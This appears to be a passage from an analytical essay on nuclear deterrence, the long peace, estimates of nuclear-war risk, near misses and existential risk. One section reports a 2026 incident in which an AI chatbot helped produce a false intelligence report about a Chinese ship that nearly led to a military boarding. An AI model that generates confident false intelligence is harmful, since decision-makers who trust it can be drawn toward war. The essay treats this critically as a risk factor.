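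The choice of comparison group matters as much as the small numbers. Bailo and Goldsmith object that Rauchhaus gave the pair of Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan. Including thousands of pairs that would never fight anyway makes countries without nuclear weapons look more peaceful than real rivals without them would be, which could hide a deterrent effect. Bell and Miller controlled for earlier conflict but still compared nuclear pairs with all the others.

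*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data with methods that allow for such differences between pairs of states, and found that other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were slower to turn to violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. These results make some deterrent effect likely, but they mostly concern disputes and crises, and provide little evidence of how often great powers would have fought without nuclear weapons.

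### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear weapons might prevent large wars but encourage small ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder proposed this idea in the 1960s, and scholars call it the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that a conflict won't become nuclear, they have less to fear from starting a limited one. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) sets out a formal model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. On this view, safer arsenals lead to more conventional fighting. Robert Jervis, who helped develop the idea, doubted that the effect was large, because a challenger could never be sure of keeping a small war under control.

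Researchers disagree about whether the paradox occurs in practice. Rauchhaus found more risk-taking in low-level disputes between nuclear-armed states, but Bell and Miller found no such difference once they accounted for how often the same states had clashed before both had nuclear weapons. Because good comparisons are scarce, Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control to study three nuclear pairs: India–Pakistan, China–India and North Korea–United States. For each, they combined other pairs of states into an artificial pair that had not acquired nuclear weapons, and compared its later level of conflict with the real pair's. Only one of the three cases fitted the general theory.

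Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. They find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in it. This would fit the Cold War, when the superpowers armed opposing sides in other countries' wars. It would also mean that people elsewhere suffer some of the harm that comes with peace between great powers.

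India and Pakistan are the most important current case. They fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The Kargil conflict followed in 1999, and further crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. According to *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood 2026), India responded to terrorist attacks with increasing force in 2016, 2019 and 2025, and Pakistan's responses grew more intense in 2019 and 2025. Fear that the May 2025 fighting could quickly turn nuclear drew US Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio into negotiating a ceasefire.

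Sood, a former Indian diplomat, thinks nuclear weapons have helped prevent a full-scale war between India and Pakistan but may encourage smaller acts of violence. He also thinks both governments have contained their crises rather skilfully. This pattern fits the stability-instability paradox, but the Kashmir dispute is older than either country's bomb, and the reasons for restraint are hard to establish even in a single case. During the Kargil conflict, for example, Indian forces did not cross the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Bailo and Goldsmith quote one scholar who, citing India's army chief, attributes this mainly to concern for world opinion, and another who infers that India feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

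If the paradox is real, it matters for existential risk because small wars can grow. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tracked annual battle deaths in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as an equally large fall. Civil wars tended to subside once they became very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. The data include only 22 interstate conflicts, far too few to show whether fear of nuclear use would interrupt escalation.

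### How long a peace has to last

A simpler test is whether wars became rarer after 1945. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) applies this test to the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Clauset counts a war as large if it is in the deadliest quarter, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths.

Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 10 of those began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset simulated histories in which nothing changed in 1945. He kept the starting dates of all 95 wars but drew the size of each one at random from the historical sizes. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

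Long quiet periods are common in the simulations because war sizes vary widely. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, so a few rare wars account for most of the deaths. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last "at least another 100–140 years" to become statistically significant. His data end in 2003, so that would be some time in the twenty-second century. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

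The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports his finding that the past five centuries averaged two systemic wars each, meaning wars that engulf the whole system of great powers. That is about a 2 per cent chance per year. At this rate, the chance of going 81 years without such a war, as the world has since 1945, is about 19 per cent (0.98^81). It falls below the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance only after about 150 years. Braumoeller also found essentially no change over 200 years in how often states used force against each other, after excluding pairs with no reason to fight, such as Bolivia and Botswana.

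Neither result shows that deterrence has failed. Clauset counted every interstate war, while the nuclear peace hypothesis concerns a handful of powerful countries. As he notes, wars between those countries could have become much rarer while wars elsewhere became more common. His test could also miss a substantial change because there are so few large wars to count, though he argues that it rules out a dramatic one.

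Other statisticians do find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched two datasets for dates when the pattern of war deaths shifted, without choosing the dates in advance or assuming a particular distribution. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars. This supports the view that the decades after 1950 were different from the ones just before, but the difference may mostly reflect how violent those earlier decades were. By Clauset's counts, there were nine large wars between 1823 and 1913, when nobody had nuclear weapons. That is about one every ten years, and the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years is only slightly lower.

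### Other explanations of the peace

Several other things that could prevent wars also spread after 1945. *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2011) found in data from 1885 to 1992 that democracy, economic interdependence and international organisations each reduce conflict between states. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits the modern state, commerce and a more cosmopolitan outlook, which would make war less acceptable and less profitable. Leaders who remembered 1945 also knew how destructive even a conventional war could be. Bell and Miller add that most nuclear-armed states are far apart.

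The evidence for these explanations also has gaps. One theory holds that a state is less likely to attack a country whose allies it trades with heavily. Choi (2024), in *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, points out that the evidence for this theory concerned disputes short of war. When he tested the theory on wars, he found no such effect.

Comparing particular rivalries helps separate the causes of peace. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little and had opposed political systems, so neither trade nor shared democracy can explain why they never went to war. Fear of nuclear war is a much better explanation, although distance and memories of the Second World War may have helped. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and are now democracies, allies and close trading partners. Only France has its own nuclear weapons, and few people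 think those weapons are the reason Germany doesn't invade.

Nuclear deterrence has probably made great-power war rarer, mainly between hostile states that had little else to restrain them, but nobody knows by how much. The size of the effect matters more over centuries than over decades, because the other causes of peace may not last. Memories of 1945 are already fading, and trade and democracy can both decline.

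### Why fewer wars can mean more existential risk

Deterrence involves the same trade-off between how often wars happen and how destructive they are that Scouras saw in cutting arsenals. In The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, Matthew Gentzel and Matthew Southey imagine a switch that makes every nuclear weapon either a hundred times more powerful or a hundred times weaker. Either setting could raise the total risk.

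The following invented figures compare a world without nuclear deterrence to one with it.

| | Without deterrence | With deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between great wars | 50 years | 400 years |
| Chance that a great war causes extinction | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 40,000 |

In this example, deterrence makes great wars eight times rarer but each one 1,000 times more likely to end in extinction, so the yearly risk of extinction is 125 times higher. Deterrence would lower that risk only if each war were less than eight times as likely to end in extinction as a war without deterrence, which here means a chance below 1 in 12,500. Someone who thinks, as Scouras does, that nuclear war could not plausibly cause extinction might accept a figure that low. Permanent collapse would also have to be counted, and it would probably add more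 risk with deterrence than without it.

The least uncertain input is the rate of great wars without nuclear deterrence, which Braumoeller puts at two per century based on five centuries of history. But that estimate rests on only about ten wars, and a modern world without nuclear weapons might be more peaceful than the seventeenth century was. The rate under deterrence is much less certain, because 81 years without a great war are statistically compatible with a true average of one every 27 years or one every several thousand. Expert forecasts and models of accidents can add some information.

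The chance that a great war ends in extinction is the least certain input, especially for a nuclear war. Nuclear-armed great powers have never fought one, and the chance depends on how severe a nuclear winter would be, which is disputed, and on whether survivors could recover. Plausible values might differ by a factor of ten or a hundred for the time between wars, but could differ by a factor of thousands for the chance of extinction. Even careful analysis of past wars provides almost no evidence about this chance.

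### The case against disarmament

Defenders of deterrence can reply that this comparison makes a world without deterrence look too safe. Kallenborn (2024), in *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity*, argues that quick, complete abolition could bring back wars between great powers, which would raise existential risk even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. Such a war could destroy the international cooperation needed to manage other dangers, and speed up military work on artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Kallenborn adds that it could destroy useful infrastructure such as Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, which launched NASA's asteroid-deflection test and would be an obvious target in a war with China.

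He also argues that disarmament might not last. Governments would still know how to build nuclear weapons, partly because inspectors would need that knowledge to detect cheating. If a great war broke out, the countries involved would probably race to rearm, and other countries might decide they needed nuclear weapons too. The new arsenals might lack secure second-strike forces and reliable crisis communications, so each side would have a reason to strike before its rival was ready. One-sided disarmament could be even worse. Gentzel and Southey expect the risk of global war would rise if the United States destroyed all its weapons overnight.

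Kallenborn's argument depends on deterrence preventing great-power wars, and the evidence for that is weak. A nuclear war would also destroy the institutions and infrastructure he wants to protect, probably more thoroughly than a conventional one. Rearmament is his strongest point, because the invented figures for a world without deterrence assumed that its wars would stay conventional. If one in eight of those wars led to rearmament and a nuclear war with a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction, the yearly risk of extinction would be about the same as under deterrence. But hastily built arsenals would probably be much smaller than today's. If that reduced the chance of extinction to 1 in 1,000 per war, the yearly risk would be slightly lower than under deterrence even if every great-power war became nuclear.

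Kallenborn's case is strongest against disarmament without trust, where each government suspects that its rivals have kept some weapons or could rearm first. He does not object to smaller arsenals or to gradual steps that reduce the risk of war.

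## What a small yearly chance of failure adds up to over centuries

Deterrence may fail, however many wars it prevents. If the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, known as the hazard rate, stays at *h*, the chance of avoiding one for *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. At 0.1 per cent a year, that chance is 90 per cent over a century, 37 per cent over a thousand years and less than 1 in 20,000 over ten thousand. Scouras (2021) points out in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that under any constant risk above zero, the chance of nuclear use approaches 100 per cent over time.

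If the hazard changes from year to year, the chance of survival is the product of each year's chance, (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃) and so on. When each year's hazard is small, this is very close to *e* raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so survival depends almost entirely on their total. If the hazard falls fast enough, that total stays finite even over unlimited time, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens stays above zero.

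In an example quoted by Nye (2022), Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, has the chance of nuclear war start at 1 per cent a year, and people cut it each year to 80 per cent of the previous year's level. The yearly chances add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.8), or 0.05, so the chance of nuclear war ever happening is about 5 per cent. Nye, a Harvard political scientist, thought people could "live moral lives with that probability".

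The total chance of war depends heavily on how fast the yearly risk falls and whether it keeps falling. At Garwin's pace, the yearly risk halves about every three years and reaches roughly 1 in 8,700 after two decades, though his arithmetic does not include a way to achieve this. If the risk fell by only 5 per cent a year, the chance of war ever occurring would be 18 per cent, and if it fell by 1 per cent a year, 63 per cent. If it fell at Garwin's pace for eleven years and then stayed at 0.1 per cent, the chance of war within a thousand years would be almost two-thirds.

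### Hellman's estimates

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer, published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. To keep it manageable, he considered only crises over Cuba. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) explains the calculation to students. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis.

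| Step | Hellman's estimate | Resulting chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | 6% |
| The event leads to a major crisis | one-third | 2% |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| That use leads to full-scale nuclear war | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

History offers some guidance on how often crises begin, but estimates of the chances of nuclear use and full-scale war are judgements about events that have never happened between nuclear powers. Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Hellman suspected that Kennedy meant full-scale war, which would make a separate step from nuclear use to full-scale war unnecessary, but Hellman included that step to avoid seeming alarmist. He later gave the range for nuclear use as 1 to 50 per cent, but his published total requires a range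 of 10 to 50 per cent.

Hellman called that total a lower bound because it left out every route to war except Cuba. That is true only if the numbers he included are not too high. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the chance of war during the crisis was about 1 in 100. Using Bundy's figure for the step from crisis to nuclear use gives 0.002 to 0.01 per cent a year, ten to fifty times lower than Hellman's range.

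Hellman later settled on a higher figure. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, his chapter in the book that Scouras edited, puts the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1 per cent a year. He thinks 10 per cent is too high because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, and 0.1 per cent too low because the world could then expect to survive about fifteen crises like the one in 1962. At 1 per cent a year, a child born today has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war during a life of 85 years. He allows a range from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent a year, which gives lifetime risks of 25 to 92 per cent.

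The upper limit of 10 per cent a year is sound, since at that rate the chance of 66 years without a nuclear war is only about 1 in 1,000. The lower limit of 1 per cent is weaker. If each crisis like Cuba has a 10 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through fifteen of them without war is 21 per cent, but at Bundy's figure of 1 per cent it is 86 per cent. One such crisis in 66 years is a rate of 1.5 per cent a year, so two-thirds of them would have to end in war to produce a risk of 1 per cent a year, which is more than even Kennedy thought likely. Accidents and smaller crises might make up the difference, but a few tenths of a per cent is easier to defend than 1 per cent.

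### What forecasters expect

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as one in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent among a sample of the American public.

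Spread over about 21 years, the experts' figure comes to 0.24 per cent a year and the superforecasters' to 0.05 per cent. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines history, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the chance of any nuclear war at about 1.1 per cent a year. If these rates stayed the same for a thousand years, small differences between them would have very large effects on the cumulative risk.

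| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 62% |
| Experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 9% |
| American public | At least 10 million deaths | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Hellman, Cuba only | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.02–0.5% | 82% to 0.7% |
| Hellman, later figure | Major nuclear war | about 1% | 0.004% |
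| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 0.002% |

The last column shows only what today's estimates would imply if nothing changed; Williams and colleagues did not ask anyone about the next thousand years. Even the near-term forecasts are rough. Few of the participants came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East. In an earlier tournament in 2022, superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Their median answer also came to about 0.05 per cent a year, although that would mean some 80 times as many deaths as an event that killed 10 million. Perhaps they expected any large nuclear war to kill that many people, but people also find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities.

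Forecasts are also hard to check against events. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 per cent. None came, but the forecast had also made that the more likely outcome. Lundgren looked at the past, using Bayesian statistics to assess three routes to nuclear war: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and the escalation of a conventional war. He estimated that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years had been above 50 per cent, or a little over 1 per cent a year.

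Newer estimates still differ. A paper presented at a seminar in October 2025 again gave medians of 5 and 1 per cent by 2045, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025). Some individuals are much more worried. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette about once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and was now playing it once for every year of the war. With one loaded chamber in six, the annual risk would have jumped from about 1.2 per cent to 17 per cent, well above the ceiling he had set for the long-run average. The Nobel physicist David Gross, in an interview summarised in Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*, gave a crude estimate of 2 per cent a year, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within about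 35 years. Neither Hellman's figure nor Gross's comes from a detailed analysis, so both deserve less weight than the surveys.

None of these numbers is the chance of extinction. A disaster that killed ten million people would be one of the worst in history, but it would kill only about one person in 800. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, an overview for people considering work on the subject, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20 to 50 per cent, but the existential risk from nuclear war over the same period at only about 0.01 per cent. On those figures, one nuclear war in 2,000 to 5,000 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The profile also cites estimates of existential risk from 0.005 to 1 per cent per century. If the rate stayed constant for ten centuries, a risk of 0.01 per cent per century would add up to about 0.1 per cent, and a risk of 1 per cent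 per century to nearly 10 per cent.

### How near misses inform the estimates

Since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, researchers study the occasions when one might have started. The yearly chance of war is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that a near miss ends in war. Hellman illustrates this approach with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Engineers could have seen the danger from these failures even while Concorde's crash record made it look like the safest aircraft in the world.

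The Cuban missile crisis produced several such warnings in a single day. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that a world war might already have begun and reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25 per cent is not an unreasonable estimate of the chance of nuclear use from that incident alone.

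The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without the permission their orders required. Another U-2 got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, while American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to escort it home. American officials who favoured invading Cuba didn't know that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

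When Bundy judged the risk, he did not know about the battlefield weapons or the submarine's torpedo, which became public only in 2002. His estimate of 1 in 100 therefore deserves less weight than his position would suggest. But Kennedy did not know about these weapons either, so they don't show that his own estimate was right. It may still have been too high, or even too low.

The Georgetown political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a fuller list of close calls can help set a lower bound on the risk, since others have presumably stayed secret, but cannot give a precise estimate. Even the lower bound depends on how dangerous each incident was. Twenty false alarms that no officer would have acted on could add up to less risk than a single incident involving a frightened submarine captain.

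Near misses continued after the Cold War. The Nation's *The Most Dangerous Game* describes how, over the Black Sea on 29 September 2022, a miscommunication between a Russian pilot and his base nearly led to the loss of a British surveillance plane. Britain belongs to NATO and has its own nuclear weapons, so the loss could have put Russia in a crisis that its leaders had not chosen.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

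*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a more recent episode, from that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report prepared using AI and circulated in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how the error spread. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the mistake look like reliable analysis. Military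 aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That is a considerable stretch, because American troops would first have had to board the ship and China would have had to respond with force. The clash would then have had to grow into a war, the war to turn nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone. In Hellman's scheme, the incident was an event that could have started a crisis but did not.

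Estimates of long-run risk based on the Cold War leave out false reports produced by AI. Such a report, about a cargo ship for example, can start a crisis without touching any system that controls nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in their information, and calls for scrutiny of conventional platforms, sensors and intelligence systems as well as nuclear ones. Schuler adds that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking what AI produces. If these errors become common, the chance of a crisis that could lead to nuclear war will rise even if governments keep AI out of launch decisions.

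### Luck or resilience

The ship incident can also serve as evidence of safety, since somebody checked the intelligence in time. The same is true of most near misses. Arkhipov argued with his captain, and Soviet procedures required three senior officers to consent before the submarine could fire. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy held back when one did. A defender of deterrence can say that fear of nuclear war made people careful when they needed to be.

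Counting crises cannot show whether luck or resilience has prevented nuclear war. If there have been 25 nuclear crises, near the total that Scouras and colleagues counted, and none led to nuclear war, the record is statistically compatible with a chance of war in each crisis anywhere from zero to about 11 per cent. It helps more to ask whether the safeguard that worked would work again. A rule that three officers must agree is a lasting protection, unlike the good judgement of one particular officer. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have involved both. Toton and Scouras, in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, trace the possible escalations in that crisis to incomplete information, improper actions by subordinates and missteps. Careful leaders can reduce such failures but not eliminate them.

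### Constant risk and uncertain risk

A constant hazard is also an assumption, and past risk varied greatly. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk in the 66 years he considered, though it was only 0.13 per cent of the time. He uses a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next such month will come. This is reasonable for the near future. If the ups and downs average out, the total risk and the chance of survival are the same as under a constant rate. But a constant rate cannot capture a lasting trend, and over centuries a trend in either direction matters more than the starting value.

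Uncertainty about the true rate makes long-run survival more likely than the average rate implies. Suppose the experts' rate and the superforecasters' rate are equally likely to be right. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a thousand years is 9 per cent at the experts' rate and 62 per cent at the superforecasters' rate, which averages to about 35 per cent. Averaging the two rates first gives about 0.15 per cent a year, and a chance of only 23 per cent. Most of the 35 per cent comes from the possibility that the risk is already low. Applying a single best guess, such as 1 per cent a year, to a thousand years therefore makes disaster seem too certain, even if the guess is fair for next year.

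### The anthropic shadow

Another objection is that people can only look back on a history they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes past records misleading about the worst disasters. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, of which 100 suffer a catastrophe that leaves survivors only one time in ten. Afterwards, 910 planets still have people on them, and only 10 of those have had the catastrophe. The 90 planets with no survivors are the "shadow". Because these are missing from the record, people on the 910 planets would on average put the risk at about 1 per cent, when it was really 10 per cent.

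The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that nobody can discover their own extinction in the historical record, but denies that this biases estimates based on that record. Survival was not guaranteed, so it still counts as evidence. If extinction rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent a year seem equally plausible at the start, the chance of surviving 81 years is 44 per cent at the higher rate and 92 per cent at the lower one. Someone who finds that humanity has survived should then think the lower rate about twice as likely as the higher one. A believer in the anthropic shadow would reply that observers find themselves alive in either case, so their survival is not evidence for either rate.

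Thomas's position is more convincing. The people on the 910 planets make a mistake only if they treat the frequency of past catastrophes as their only evidence and forget that they might not have been there to count them. The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for events that kill everyone. If 99 nuclear wars in 100 leave survivors, almost every planet that had one would still have people who remembered it. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore evidence about how often nuclear war happens, although 81 years is a short record. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because few nuclear wars, if any, would cause it.

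### Why the risk has to fall

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad examines what constant risk implies for the value of preventing extinction. He starts from a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same existential risk, *r*. The expected number of centuries that humanity completes is then (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4 if the risk is 20 per cent per century and 99 if it is 1 per cent. If one generation removed all the risk in its own century, the expected number would rise by exactly one. Later generations would still face the same risk every century and would eventually go extinct.

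Many people who work on existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period that will end if people get through it. In that case, surviving this century could secure an enormous future. Thorstad argues that this would require the risk to fall very far, soon, and then stay low. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, existential risk from all causes must average below 0.007 per cent a year, and for a million years, below about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Thorstad finds no strong enough reason to expect such a fall, after considering several that include growing wisdom, greater spending on safety as people become richer, and settlements on other planets.

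His scepticism may be excessive, since nobody can foresee the institutions of the next thousand years. But he is right to put the burden of proof on those who claim that a policy protects humanity over the long run. They should be able to explain why the danger will keep shrinking under that policy.

Deterrence may become safer as rivals learn each other's limits and take precautions after frightening crises. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after 1962, and the Soviet Union never put nuclear missiles in Cuba again. But Hellman took the later blockade threat and the missile-defence dispute as signs that governments had not learned enough. Each new nuclear-armed state also has to learn for itself. The number of pairs that might fight grows from one with two such states to 36 with nine, though many of those pairs are friendly. New technology can also undo what earlier generations learned,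 as the Chinese ship suggests.

Governments that practise brinkmanship even have a reason to keep the risk above zero, though they can still make accidents rarer while relying on retaliation to prevent a deliberate attack. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies together, including a crisis communications network and reviews to prevent accidental use, would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. That would raise the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years from 9 to about 30 per cent. The median expert gave the network and the reviews each only a 15 per cent chance of being adopted.

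Halving the risk once is also far from enough. In a comment on the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks*, Hellman applied an old standard for accidental nuclear explosions and calculated that the risk of full-scale nuclear war would have to be around 0.0005 per cent a year to count as acceptable. Reducing the experts' 0.24 per cent to that level would take about nine halvings. Better procedures might achieve the first few, but the rest would probably require rivals to stop needing to threaten each other, as France and Germany did.

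Deterrence is therefore easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent one. At the yearly rate the experts estimated, relying on it for another 50 years carries about an 11 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people, and 500 years carries a 70 per cent chance. The 50-year risk might be worth taking if governments used the time to build something safer, but nuclear threats give them no particular reason to do so while the peace seems to be holding.

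## Which existential risks a threat can reach

Humanity could destroy itself through nuclear war, engineered diseases, laboratory accidents, climate change or AI systems that nobody controls. A threat that restrains a rival government from nuclear war may do nothing to prevent the others.

### Four conditions for deterring an actor

A threat of punishment can prevent a dangerous act only if four conditions hold. Someone must choose the act, because a threat works by changing a decision. Others must be able to identify who did it. That actor must have something to lose, and must learn of the threat early enough to change course.

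A threat can fail because just one condition is unmet. Suppose a government will call off an attack only if the chance of retaliation exceeds one third. If investigators could trace only a quarter of attacks, the chance of retaliation could never exceed a quarter, however determined the defender was. In theory, threatening greater harm would make up for this, but it would also make retaliating against the wrong country far worse.

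Deterrence by denial has fewer requirements than deterrence by punishment. A stockpile of vaccines makes a biological attack less likely to succeed even if nobody finds the attacker or the attacker is willing to die.

| Danger | Does the actor choose the act? | Can others identify it? | Does it have something to lose? | Does it learn of the threat in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear war | Yes | Almost always | Yes | Yes |
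| Accidental nuclear war | Not knowingly | Usually | Yes | Yes, but it may not help |
| State biological weapons | Yes | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Groups that want mass death | Yes | Usually | Little or nothing | Yes |
| Laboratory accidents | Only the risky work | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Only a tiny share each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably |

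Deliberate nuclear war fits the conditions best. Leaders have cities to lose, and they could not expect to attack anonymously. Satellites can detect launches and nuclear forensics can help trace a bomb, as Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of the American nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos point out in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*.

A leader who starts an accidental war because of a false alarm does make a choice, but believes enemy missiles are already on their way. Punishment then seems certain whether or not the leader fires, so the threat of it gives no reason to hold back.

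### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A government that uses a biological weapon has plenty to lose, but its victims may never be able to prove who attacked them. Symptoms can take days or weeks to appear, and the outbreak may look natural. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could lead to more weapons of this kind and flood investigators with disinformation about the culprit.

Even a very large weapons programme can stay hidden. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositary governments. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

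Soviet leaders then expanded their programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States was cheating too. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections it had no good way to convince him.

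In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory, but others, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

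By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

Fear of American nuclear retaliation may have kept the Soviet Union from using biological weapons, though nobody can be sure. It did not stop the Soviet Union from making them, since nobody had threatened nuclear war over production and nobody could prove it was happening. Production is hard to prove because the fermenters that grow microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a small hidden sample is enough to replace a stockpile after inspectors leave.

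The programme was also dangerous in itself. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak in Sverdlovsk stayed local. But smallpox does spread, and many countries stopped vaccinating against it after it disappeared from nature in the late 1970s. A smallpox leak could have killed far more people, including in countries with no part in the Cold War, without anyone deciding to attack.

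### Bostrom's four kinds of vulnerability

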